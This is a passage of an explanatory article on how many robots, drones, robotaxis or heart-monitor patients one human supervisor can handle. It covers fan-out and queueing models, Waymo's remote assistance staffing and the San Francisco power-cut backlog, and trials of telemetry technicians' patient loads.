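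Cummings and Mitchell measured these delays in a simulation with 12 participants, each of whom supervised four aircraft on missions against enemy air defences. Everyone completed two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 events that required a change of plan and one with 13. Four groups of three each used a different kind of decision support. The most basic was a table of text, and the most automated armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

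Unnoticed problems caused far more delay than queues, with a mean of 264 seconds compared with 35. The interaction itself took a mean of 82 seconds. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 per cent of aircraft waiting time in the quieter session and 72 per cent in the busier one. Typically, an aircraft circled needlessly because the operator had forgotten to fire, or flew into a danger zone while nobody redirected it.

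Using the wait times from the busier session in the formula lowered predicted capacity by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the decision support. The reduction was 36 per cent even for the most automated system, whose operators had the fewest commands to give.

Another of the four systems highlighted future bottlenecks in the schedule and recommended changes, but this advice added to the operators' load. They became absorbed in perfecting the schedule, and in the busier session they lost track of the aircraft and let long queues build up.

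Only three people used each system, so the comparison between systems is weak, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalising from so few. The simulation also ran several times faster than real time, so its delays in seconds should not be applied elsewhere. Every participant had four aircraft throughout, so the reduction of 36 to 67 per cent is a change in calculated capacity. The experiment did not test whether people could handle fewer aircraft than the original formula predicts. The finding most likely to hold elsewhere is that operators can lose more time to problems they miss than to problems they are busy solving.

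### What the operator believes about the robot

Neglect time depends on the operator as well as the robot. Olsen and Wood first tried to measure it by giving a robot a random goal and timing how long it ran alone, but the results were consistently too high. Video showed that participants redirected robots early when they saw a dead end ahead, and set short, safe goals because they did not trust the robots to get around obstacles.

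Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, split neglect time into how long the robot can operate by itself and how long the operator thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper bound on fan-out. Actual fan-out falls further below this bound the more the operator misjudges how long the robot can operate alone. In their study, the new model predicted fan-out more accurately than the two most common earlier models, which both overestimated it.

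The older formula illustrates the effect. Suppose a robot can run for 60 seconds, but a cautious operator returns to it after 30. The effective neglect time is then 30 seconds, and fan-out drops from 60/20 + 1 = 4 to 30/20 + 1 = 2.5. An operator who believes the robot can run for 90 seconds leaves it idle for 30 seconds in every cycle. If engineers extend the robot's run time to two minutes, the cautious operator gains nothing until experience or a better display leads them to wait longer.

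*Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) compared a new fan-out model with two earlier ones in another test domain and also found the new model more accurate. After a correction for measurement error, the new model's predictions had an upper limit, while those of the earlier models did not. This matters for very capable robots. Under the original formula, a robot that runs alone for ten hours and then needs 20 seconds of attention has a fan-out of 1,801, which is more robots than most employers would assign to one person.

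### Why one study allows larger teams

Mau (2007), in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, reaches the seemingly opposite conclusion that the largest team one person can manage is never smaller than the fan-out estimate. Mau derived this mathematically and checked it in simulations. The size of the largest team depended on how much interaction and neglect times varied and on the order in which the operator helped the robots.

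A small calculation shows how this can be true although robots also have to wait. Keep the averages of 60 and 20 seconds, but let the individual times vary at random, following an exponential distribution. The operator helps robots in the order in which they ask, notices every request at once and loses no time in switching. Queueing theory then gives these values:

| Robots assigned | Utilisation | Mean wait in the queue | Waits longer than 60 s | Robots running alone, on average |
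|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47% | 5 s | 1% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 65% | 12 s | 4% | 2.0 |
| 4 | 79% | 21 s | 10% | 2.4 |
| 5 | 89% | 32 s | 19% | 2.7 |
| 6 | 95% | 47 s | 31% | 2.8 |

The fan-out formula assumes a perfect rotation, in which four robots keep the operator busy all the time and no robot waits. When the times vary, the four robots sometimes all run smoothly and sometimes form a queue. The operator is idle 21 per cent of the time, yet robots wait 21 seconds on average. A fifth and a sixth robot would use some of the idle time and slightly increase the number at work. The limit is therefore above four if it means the point at which the operator has no time left, but it may well be below four if it is set by a tolerable wait.

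The disagreement therefore comes largely from what each side counts as a loss. Mau looks for the largest team that a person can keep running, because more robots may get more work done without taking more human time. Cummings and Mitchell deduct all the time that vehicles spend waiting. Their data also come from people who overlooked aircraft, which a mathematical operator does only if the modeller includes such lapses. Mau's result is a reason to doubt that fan-out is a strict upper limit, but it doesn't show that real operators can safely exceed it.

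The table also shows a problem with the waiting-time formula, because waits depend on team size. Waits measured with four robots give a capacity of 2.5, and waits measured with two give 3.4. The calculated capacity roughly matches the team size only for a team of about three, where a wait of 12 seconds gives a capacity of 2.9. Anyone who uses the formula should measure waits with the number of robots they intend to assign. The formula also treats a robot's time in the queue as if it occupied the operator, who is helping another robot whose interaction time is already counted. It works better as a penalty for idle robots than as a description of how the operator spends time.

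Operators can shorten waits by choosing which robot to help first. Suppose one robot needs 10 seconds of help and another needs 60. If the operator starts with the shorter task, the other robot waits 10 seconds instead of 60. Mau proposes a scheduling method that favours tasks after which robots can soon work by themselves again. In a simulated survey, robots covered the area much faster with this method than when the operator helped them in the order their requests came in. The method suits robots that can all wait equally safely, but a robot in immediate danger has to come first, however long it takes to help.

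### Vessels and vehicles that cannot wait

A search robot in rubble can usually stop and wait until an operator is free. Cummings and Mitchell, who consider their analysis relevant to vehicles on and under the water too, point out that waiting can be extremely hazardous for an underwater vehicle that has to surface to communicate.

Suppose that vessels had the same neglect and interaction times as the robots in the table, and that at most 5 per cent of requests may wait longer than the time limit. If the limit is 60 seconds, one operator can supervise three vessels but not four. If it is 20 seconds, one operator can supervise only one vessel, because with two, 9 per cent of requests would wait too long. A shorter time limit can thus reduce the supervisory span to less than half the fan-out figure, even when the vessels' autonomy is unchanged.

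Even these limits are optimistic. The calculation covers only time in the queue, and the operator still has to understand the problem and act on it within the same time limit. The calculation also assumes that requests are independent, so a storm or road closure that affects the whole fleet would make waits longer.

In *Attention and Communication*, Nickerson and Skiena (2005) examine vehicles that can't wait for an operator. They imagine cars that drive themselves along ordinary streets but need a remote driver at every roundabout, and that must keep moving with the traffic. Because the operator can drive only one car at a time, a planner has to space the cars so that no two are in roundabouts at the same time.

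Fan-out then equals the time for the whole route divided by the time spent in the difficult stretches. If these make up 30 per cent of the route, the formula gives 3.3 cars. In simulations by Nickerson and Skiena, the benefit of running cars in parallel was equivalent to 2.8 cars when they took different routes and 2.3 when they all took the same one. At 70 per cent, the formula gives 1.4, compared with 1.2 and 1.1 in the simulations. The simulated operator made no mistakes, so the shortfall of roughly 15 to 30 per cent comes from scheduling alone.

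Nickerson and Skiena also quote an average of 161 seconds per intervention in remote driving, from *Evaluation of Operator Interventions in Autonomous Off-Road Driving* (Scholtz, Antonishek and Young, 2003). They use the figure to question whether one person can supervise four vehicles, a ratio that people in the field often mentioned at the time. If four cars need help at once and each takes 161 seconds, the last one waits 483 seconds, or just over eight minutes, while the operator helps the other three. Under the fan-out formula, a fan-out of 4 requires neglect time to be three times interaction time, so each car would have to drive for the same 483 seconds without attention between interventions.

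Nickerson and Skiena treat the 161 seconds as the time a vehicle occupies the operator. The figure does not measure how quickly the operator responds, so it would be a mistake to use it as an intervention latency. It also comes from off-road vehicles of more than twenty years ago. Nickerson and Skiena hesitate to generalise from one study and note that a better interface might shorten the interventions.

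Scholtz, Antonishek and Young (2004), in *Operator Interventions in Autonomous Off-Road Driving*, compared interventions in arid and wooded terrain and the time operators needed to gain situation awareness. Scholtz (2004), in *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, used intervention and awareness times from both terrains to conclude that one operator could feasibly control two vehicles. She added that an operator could also combine one vehicle with another task, but only some tasks would be suitable, and keeping the operator aware of the vehicle would be a problem.

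### The 70 per cent ceiling

Planners often limit an operator's utilisation to 70 per cent. Cummings and Mitchell write that people perform significantly worse above this level, and they credit the finding to three earlier works, including an article by Cummings and Guerlain (2007) on how many autonomous vehicles an operator can control. The limit is therefore older than the aircraft experiment, which did not test it and reported no performance figures above or below 70 per cent.

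The queueing formula from the control-room example supports a ceiling on utilisation, but not 70 per cent in particular. The average wait rises without a sudden change, from 0.75 times the length of a task at 60 per cent utilisation to 1.17 times at 70 per cent and twice at 80 per cent. Whether 70 per cent is low enough depends on how long a request can wait.

The utilisation ceiling strongly affects how many robots one operator can supervise. In the perfect rotation of the first example, each robot takes up 25 per cent of the operator's time, so two robots stay below a 70 per cent ceiling and three exceed it. In the example with random variation, three robots would stay below the ceiling, at 65 per cent, because a robot that has to wait sends fewer requests for help. A fan-out of 4 assumes full utilisation, so it has to be recalculated for a 70 per cent ceiling.

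One experiment gives some support for leaving operators with time to spare. Whetten and colleagues had 48 people search simulated buildings for bombs, 16 of them alone and the others in pairs. In the simpler version, which had six bomb-detecting robots, people working alone kept an average of 3.47 robots active, compared with 2.19 per person in the pairs. In a harder version with 14 robots, some of which cleared mines, members of pairs answered 42 per cent more of a simulated commander's questions than people working alone did. They also reported less time pressure and mental effort. Three quarters of those who worked alone felt that they had been at least somewhat unsuccessful.

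Whetten and colleagues argue that fan-out can fall without harming performance, but their evidence for this is less convincing than their evidence on workload. In the simpler task, people found an average of 5 bombs alone and 3.56 per person in pairs. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only eight people working alone in that task, the experiment could easily have missed a real decline. The robots had also begun to run out of work, since there were only five buildings to search. In a separate computer simulation, teams with spare capacity did better than those working at or near their maximum.

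A utilisation ceiling mainly limits queues, in which vehicles wait because the operator is busy. In the aircraft experiment, queues were a smaller problem than loss of situation awareness, which Cummings and Mitchell recorded when an aircraft needed help and the operator was not doing any other task. A utilisation log would show that time as free. An operator can therefore stay well below 70 per cent utilisation and still leave a vehicle in trouble for several minutes. An employer who relies on the log might then assign that operator another vehicle.

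## Remote assistance for robotaxis

The fan-out experiments gave each operator a fixed group of robots. Waymo, the leading US robotaxi company, organises the work more like a call centre. When a car needs help deciding what to do, it sends a request to a pool of agents. An available agent answers it, then takes the next request, usually from a different car. The industry calls this remote assistance, advice or confirmation given from afar to a vehicle that keeps driving itself.

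Much of the public information comes from an inquiry by the US senator Edward Markey. On 3 February 2026 he wrote to Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, and to May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office published the replies in one file, which opens with Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. The letters are the companies' own accounts, written to a critic who wanted tighter rules, and outsiders have checked little of what the companies claim. However, the certification organisation TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme in 2025 and, according to Waymo, confirmed that the company followed the industry's best practice for remote assistance.

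### From request to answer

Motional's letter describes a typical request. A car meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point, stops, and sends the remote centre a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around a blockage. The car then checks its surroundings again and carries out the manoeuvre only if it can do so safely. Motional's agents see through the exterior cameras and sensors but cannot see into the cabin. Zoox's agents can also hear audio from the vehicle and see its planned actions.

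Some requests are much harder than others. Waymo's agents may check whether a cabin is clean, or suggest a path around an obstacle. The company's software sends each request only to an agent certified to handle it. A more experienced group, the Event Response Team, deals with collisions, the police and towing.

A robotaxi may keep driving while it waits for remote assistance. Waymo writes that its cars sometimes ask for help even when they could confidently proceed, and that they continue to make their own driving decisions in the meantime. Advice arrives within "a matter of seconds" on average, including transmission and the agent's review. The car resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. If nobody answers a request from one of Aurora's trucks, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. An unanswered request should therefore delay the vehicle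 rather than cause a crash, provided the vehicle has somewhere safe to wait.

All seven companies say that the vehicle makes the final decision. May Mobility's system can reject, adjust or delay an agent's suggestion. Waymo gives the example of a car that held back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it.

### Where assistance becomes remote driving

In remote driving, a person controls the vehicle's steering, braking and acceleration directly. In its letter, Tesla confirms that it allows this only after its agents have tried everything else. An agent can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Tesla says remote driving lets an agent move a badly placed car sooner than a field worker could reach it.

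Waymo writes that it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool that lets a specially trained agent move a stopped car from a fast road onto the shoulder. The agent prompts the car to creep forward at 2 mph with the wheels at a fixed angle. As of February, Waymo had used the tool only in training. Because the agent starts the movement but doesn't steer continuously, the tool falls somewhere between remote assistance and remote driving.

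An agent who is driving a car remotely cannot help another car at the same time, but one who is answering a question is free again within seconds.

### Forty-three vehicles per agent

On 17 February 2026, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. Waymo was operating in six US cities that month. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reports that it had a commercial service in 13 metropolitan areas by 1 September, and that the company keeps its exact fleet sizes private. The ratio may have risen or fallen since February.

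Waymo's agents see a car only after it has requested help. They don't monitor cars, individually or in groups, so nobody is watching for mistakes that a car fails to detect. The ratio of 43 cars per agent is therefore not evidence that one person can watch 43 systems.

The ratio also compares the 70 agents on duty at one time with the whole fleet of 3,000 vehicles, some of which will be charging or parked. The 70 include the Event Response Team, whose members may spend much longer on a collision than other agents spend on a blocked lane. Some agents on duty will also be on a break. May Mobility's agents, for instance, rest for 10 minutes after every 75 minutes of work, so on average about 12 per cent of them are on a break.

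Whether 43 vehicles per agent is many or few depends on how often the vehicles send requests and how long each request takes. All seven companies withheld the frequency, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo's other figures give only a loose upper bound. Its cars provide over 400,000 rides a week, or roughly 2,400 an hour. Assuming each request occupies an agent for 30 seconds, 70 agents can handle at most 8,400 requests an hour, or 3.5 per ride. The ratio of 43 is therefore consistent with three requests per ride or with one per hundred rides.

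The companies give two main reasons for withholding the figure. Waymo regards it as a trade secret that would reveal its engineering progress to competitors. May Mobility argues that companies don't measure requests in a standard way, so comparisons could mislead. The second argument has some merit, because Waymo's cars resolve most requests themselves, so a count of requests sent would be far higher than a count of requests answered. A regulator could solve this problem by defining both counts.

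Even an accurate figure for the frequency of remote assistance would soon be out of date. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 per cent, because its cars have become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. Waymo also reports that requests per mile have fallen materially.

### How many agents a fleet needs

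With assumed values, the calculation is simple. The number of agents whose full time the requests take up is

agents = vehicles × requests per vehicle-hour × seconds per request / 3,600.

A fleet of 3,000 vehicles that each send one request an hour, at 30 seconds per request, needs the full time of 25 agents. If each vehicle sends six requests an hour, the fleet needs 150. Longer requests also raise the number, to 100 agents if each vehicle sends one two-minute request an hour.

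A company must employ more people than this minimum because requests come at random, but a shared pool needs less spare capacity than separate operators do. Suppose each vehicle sends two requests an hour, handling times vary at random around 30 seconds, and 70 agents cover 43 vehicles each, which gives a utilisation of 71 per cent. If each agent handled only their own vehicles, a request would wait about a minute on average. If all 70 share one queue, fewer than 1 request in 100 waits at all. Even at 93 per cent utilisation, the average wait in the pool stays below three seconds. Queueing alone therefore can't justify applying the 70 per cent ceiling that planners use for single operators to a large pool, although agents may still need the slack for rest.

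The disadvantage of a pool is that it fails with little warning. Suppose the same 70 agents face a sudden tripling of requests, to six per vehicle per hour of driving, and each vehicle must stand still until someone answers. Requests initially arrive at 18,000 an hour, but the agents can handle only 8,400. After ten minutes, about 1,000 vehicles are stationary. Because stationary vehicles send no further requests, the number levels off at about 1,600, more than half the fleet. Each request then takes over 11 minutes to resolve, mostly because of the wait for an agent, which was close to zero before the increase.

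A company can respond by adding agents or by reducing the number of cars on the road. According to its letter, Zoox tracks in real time how busy its agents are, and it can call in more agents, transfer work to another centre or make fewer robotaxis available.

### The San Francisco power cut

Something close to this overload happened on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send an agent a confirmation request before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also acknowledged that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog and delayed responses, which added to congestion.

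The company gave a fuller account in a January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. According to Waymo (2026), traffic signals began to fail around noon, and its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for remote assistance rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark intersections until an agent replied. At about 5.55 p.m., Waymo suspended its ride service and began to park its cars or call them back to their depots. Some cars had already been returning since 3 p.m. because Waymo's own facilities had lost power.

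Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least 120 seconds in which, by the commission's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself; in the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops with other causes, such as heavy traffic, so not all 1,593 should be attributed to slow answers.

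The SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, reports "over 1500" stalled robotaxis in its summary of a hearing on 2 March. That figure probably counts stops rather than cars, because Waymo had only 829 cars in the area. The two accounts agree on retrievals, of which the authority counts at least 63, just under 4 per cent of 1,593. It also reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires. The surge slowed Waymo's responses both to its cars and to first responders calling its hotline.

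If all 829 cars had requested help at the same moment, with 70 agents free and each answer taking 30 seconds, the last car would have waited roughly six minutes, and about two thirds of the cars would have stood still for more than two. The day's average load would still have looked harmless, because each car would have made only one request. The short waits calculated for a pool of agents do not apply when a single event, such as a power cut, causes hundreds of cars to request help together.

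The dark signals also created more work per agent for the same number of requests. On an ordinary day, the cars resolve most requests before an agent answers. At dark intersections, by Waymo's account, cars that had asked for confirmation waited for it.

Waymo attributes the delays to the volume of requests. The outage also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and lost connections may have contributed. Outsiders cannot separate the two causes because Waymo has not published its response times for that evening. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist, told Fortune (2025) that the stalls looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

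Photographs from that evening showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the company treats each car's request separately. An agent who answers requests in order of arrival may give permission to a car that cannot move because the one in front is still waiting. Scheduling methods that favour short tasks work well for independent search robots but have the same weakness here.

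Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out so that its cars send fewer requests. Both changes address surges caused by power outages, but an earthquake or a flood could cause a surge for other reasons. At the March hearing, Waymo's representatives described a new system for ranking problems by priority, but declined to disclose the ratio of remote operators to vehicles or when the company would increase its capacity.

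### Signal delay and the 300-millisecond limit

Public discussion of remote assistance often concentrates on signal delay, the time that information takes to travel between vehicle and agent. Markey's office collected these one-way figures, partly from the letters and partly from later correspondence:

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
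| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms (median) | – |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms (median) | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms back to it | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |

Aurora and Tesla supplied neither an average nor a worst case. Waymo's medians reveal nothing about its slowest transmissions.

Markey's office compares these figures with a delay of 300 milliseconds, at which it says research suggests remote driving can become dangerous. It cites a single 2019 conference paper by Neumeier and colleagues, and does not specify the speed or driving task to which the limit applies, or whether the limit covers one direction or the round trip. The last omission affects the comparison considerably, because Waymo's US median of 150 milliseconds in one direction is half the limit, but the round trip takes 300 milliseconds, which equals it. Waymo's median from abroad is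 500 milliseconds for the round trip.

Some limit of this kind is plausible for remote driving, because the driver sees each hazard late and the car receives each command late. The delay also affects steering, since a driver who corrects the car's path several times a second would be reacting to a position the car has already left. In 300 milliseconds, a car covers 4.2 metres at 50 km/h, but only 1.3 metres at Tesla's maximum of 10 mph. The tolerable delay therefore depends on speed, and a limit in milliseconds means little unless the speed is also given.

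The 300-millisecond limit matters little for remote assistance. If an agent takes five seconds to look at the scene and reply, a 300-millisecond round trip makes up less than 6 per cent of the total. Even with an instant connection, the agent couldn't prevent a collision one second away, so the vehicle has to avoid collisions by itself, as the companies argue. Markey's office argues that every millisecond counts when a vehicle needs guidance in a dangerous situation, but concedes that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance.

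Outdated information is a risk in remote assistance too, mostly because the scene can change while the agent is deciding. A gap in traffic may close during those five seconds, however good the network is. The main protection is the vehicle's own check before it moves. Companies can usually shorten intervention latency more by employing enough agents and asking clearer questions than by cutting 100 milliseconds from the connection.

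### A wrong answer in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop in this situation. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash. These details come from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

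The agency does not give the time between the prompt and the answer. A log of response times would have recorded the wrong "No" as a completed request, and if it came within seconds, it would have looked like good service, even though a faster wrong answer would only have sent the car past the bus sooner.

Markey's office asks whether the agent held a US driver's licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. Neither explanation looks likely on the known facts. The agent worked in Michigan, and only Waymo's agents abroad lack US licences. As far as the preliminary account shows, the bus kept its stop arms out throughout the exchange, so a picture half a second old would probably have shown them too. The agent may have misread the picture, misunderstood the question or had a poor view. The investigation was still open when the agency published its account in March.

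The case also shows a limit to the assurance that vehicles will reject dangerous advice. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there. In Austin, the car had correctly stopped and requested help with a fact it could not determine. The lane ahead was presumably clear, so the car had little basis for overruling the agent's wrong answer, and it proceeded.

The mistaken "no" put children at risk, whereas a mistaken "yes" would have delayed the car by perhaps a minute. For questions like this, a company could ask a second agent to confirm any "no", or keep the car waiting until its own sensor data supported the answer. Either step would lengthen the average response time, so a company that judged its agents mainly by speed would count it as a loss. Waymo measures its agents on correctness as well as handling time, and withdraws their certification immediately after a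 mistake.

Rare mistakes add up in a large fleet. At one request per vehicle-hour, 3,000 vehicles send 72,000 requests a day. If agents answered all of them and got one in a thousand wrong, they would give 72 wrong answers a day. Most would presumably be harmless, but a company needs to know the error rate for each type of question, and none of the seven letters includes those rates.

Human drivers made the same mistake that morning. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were ordinary passenger vehicles. A month earlier, on 10 December, Waymo had announced a software recall covering 3,067 cars while the federal road safety agency was examining previous incidents with school buses in Austin.

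### Rules on response times and staffing

California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds and, when local emergency officials close an area, must direct their vehicles to leave it within two minutes of receiving the officials' message. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists the emergency provisions as in force since 1 July 2026.

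Both limits apply to communication between the company and public officials, so the 30-second limit does not restrict how long a car may wait for an agent's answer. It would still have mattered in December, when, according to the SFCTA, one response to the city took almost an hour. To answer officials within 30 seconds during a surge, a company will probably need hotline staff who cannot be tied up by requests from cars.

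The rules also set licensing and training standards for remote drivers and assistants, but the department's summary mentions no maximum number of vehicles per agent. Such a cap would be easy to check, but it would treat a fleet that needs help once a day the same as one that needs it every ten minutes. A limit on a high percentile of waiting times for requests would address the delay directly, and would apply during surges as well as quiet periods.

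California's new reporting requirements will cover only some robotaxi stops. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that companies must now report each "vehicle immobilization". The term covers a stop in an active traffic lane after which someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, on the spot or remotely. It does not cover a car that blocks an intersection for ten minutes, gets an answer from remote assistance and drives on. At least 96 per cent of the 1,593 stops during the power cut would therefore have gone unreported under this heading. The utilities commission's measure, which counts stops of 120 seconds or more, captures many more of them. Companies must also report whether several vehicles from one manufacturer were immobilised at the same time, which could help regulators recognise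 a fleet-wide failure.

The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance. After the power cut, Missy Cummings of George Mason University, who led the aircraft experiment on waiting times, argued that regulators need to control how companies use remote operation (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). Markey has asked the federal road safety agency to investigate the industry's practices and is working on a bill to regulate them (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*).

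## How many heart-rhythm displays one technician can watch

Hospital technicians who watch heart monitors often have about as many patients each as Waymo had vehicles per remote assistance agent. But a technician has every patient's heart rhythm on screen for the whole shift and is expected to notice problems, while a Waymo agent sees a car only after it sends a help request.

In hospital central telemetry, each patient wears electrodes and a transmitter that sends the electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity, to a central station. The technician, also known as a monitor watcher, checks the alarms, interprets the rhythm and phones the ward if a patient needs attention. The station may be on the ward, elsewhere in the hospital or in another building.

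The number of patients one technician watches varies widely. Funk, Ruppel and colleagues (2016), in *Use of Monitor Watchers in Hospitals*, surveyed 413 people in the United States, almost all of them nurses, and 61 per cent said their hospital used monitor watchers. For the average load, the mean answer was 29 patients per watcher, with answers from 4 to 80. For the maximum load, it was 38, with answers from 8 to 100. Fewer than 150 people answered each of these questions, and they may have been estimating. Segall, Joines and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of remote cardiac monitoring system design on response time*, give a range of 16 to 72 patients.

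Hospitals seem to have chosen these numbers with little evidence. Among respondents who knew whether their hospital had analysed the impact of using watchers, three quarters said it had not. The same number of displays can also mean different amounts of work, since 22 per cent of respondents said that watchers also worked as unit clerks.

### The 2015 laboratory trial

*Patient Load Effects on Response Time to Critical Arrhythmias in Cardiac Telemetry* (Segall, Hobbs and colleagues, 2015) tested the effect of load directly by assigning 42 telemetry technicians and cardiac nurses to watch 16, 24, 32, 40 or 48 patients for four hours. The displays showed real recorded ECGs, and participants documented events and made phone calls as they would at work. One simulated patient went into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping blood and the patient dies within minutes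 without treatment. The researchers timed how long each participant took to report it.

Participants took significantly longer to respond as they monitored more patients, and they also did worse at their other tasks. Those monitoring 48 patients missed the researchers' goal of responding in less than 20 seconds significantly more often than those with any other number of patients.

More displays could delay detection because the technician takes longer to check them all. Suppose a technician looks at each display for one second in turn, and no alarm sounds. With 16 patients, the technician reaches every display within 16 seconds. With 48, a full round takes 48 seconds, and a fibrillation that starts at a random moment goes unseen for more than 20 seconds in 58 per cent of cases. Phone calls and paperwork interrupt the rounds and make the wait longer. Alarms on real monitors shorten the search,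 but the technician may still be on the phone about another patient when one sounds.

The trial gives firmer evidence that load matters than it does about how often technicians respond late. Each participant had only one fibrillation to detect, and the 42 participants were split among five loads, or about eight per load. Even if all eight people at one load had reported within 20 seconds, the true failure rate at that load could still be as high as 31 per cent (the 95 per cent upper limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/8)). To show with the same confidence that no more than 5 per cent of reports are late, researchers would need 59 participants with no failures.

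The participants also met an emergency much sooner than most technicians do at work. *Indication-specific event rates among hospitalized patients undergoing continuous cardiac monitoring* reports that 3.7 per cent of 72,199 telemetry orders at the Cleveland Clinic, a large US hospital group, led to a call for the emergency response team, and about half of those calls were for cardiac problems. If every order ran for three days, the longest allowed before a doctor has to renew it, a technician with 48 patients would see one cardiac emergency about every 82 hours, or roughly seven 12-hour shifts. Everyone in the trial saw one within four hours. Technicians who rarely see an emergency may respond more slowly, so delays at work could be longer than those in the trial.

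### Whether the trial supports a limit of 40 patients

Later publications have drawn a rule of thumb from the trial. Funk and colleagues cite it as evidence that technicians responsible for more than 40 patients are significantly slower to identify serious arrhythmias, or abnormal heart rhythms. A case commentary from AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality, repeats the figure but notes that little evidence exists to guide remote telemetry.

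The figure is accurate only as a loose description of the result. The only load above 40 patients in the trial was 48, so the results can't show where any sharp change between the two occurs.

The trial also does not show that 40 patients is a safe load. Response times rose across the range of loads. Participants with 40 patients missed the goal less often than those with 48, but their failure rate could still be too high for a hospital that wants nearly every fibrillation reported within 20 seconds. With about eight people per load, the trial could easily have missed a real difference between 32 and 40. The trial supports a general preference for smaller loads and gives a specific reason to doubt that 48 is safe, but a manager who sets the limit at 40 is choosing the highest load that did not stand out as worse in a small experiment.

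The apparent limit also depends on the 20-second goal. With a 10-second goal, significant differences might have appeared at smaller loads, and with a 60-second goal they might not have appeared at all.

### From the technician to the bedside

Response time in the trial ended when the participant reported the fibrillation. Intervention latency is longer because it also includes the time someone takes to reach the patient's bed with a defibrillator.

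Some of the delay in alerting a nurse can occur before the technician is required to call. University of Toledo (2025) requires its remote technicians to phone the nurse immediately about ventricular fibrillation or a stopped heart. They must do the same for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, once it has lasted longer than 10 seconds. If the technician then takes 20 seconds to report it, the nurse hears about it 30 seconds after it began. For a flat battery or a poor signal, the technician has three to five minutes.

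In their 2022 study, Segall and colleagues simulated arrhythmias on two working wards in each of three hospitals to examine the whole response, from the monitor watchers to the wards. They timed the monitor watchers in 62 simulations and the response on the wards, usually by nurses, in 128. According to the study's registration, Duke University's *Effect of Monitoring System Design on Response Time to Cardiac Arrhythmias*, the simulated patients had either ventricular fibrillation or pulseless ventricular tachycardia.

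Responses were faster on wards with an on-site monitoring station than on those with a remote one. Participants' experience made no difference. Responses were slower when nurses felt busier, so reducing a technician's load may do little for a patient whose nurse is too busy to respond.

Responses were faster when an intermediary passed the message from the watcher to the nurse than when the watcher contacted the nurse directly. The researchers had hypothesized the opposite, since every extra link ought to add time. The result also conflicts with an earlier comparison of two hospitals, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Simulations for Comparing Remote Telemetry Monitoring Systems* (2018), in which the hospital with more direct communication responded faster to unannounced simulations of cardiac arrest.

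This may be because an intermediary at a desk can answer immediately, while the patient's own nurse may be busy with someone else. In the survey by Funk and colleagues, 70 per cent of respondents said that watchers called the nurse's mobile phone, and 85 per cent said that watchers turned to the charge nurse, who runs the shift, if the patient's nurse did not answer. Each failed attempt adds to the delay. A direct call is probably quicker when the nurse answers at once, but an intermediary may prevent some of the longest delays.

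Neither study can settle the question. The 2018 study compared only two hospitals, so any other difference between them could explain its result. The 2022 study covered six wards, but Segall and colleagues acknowledge that they had limited ability to separate the factors they studied from other differences between the wards. A hospital that wants to know which route is faster would have to time both on its own wards.

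### Forty-eight patients per technician in Cleveland

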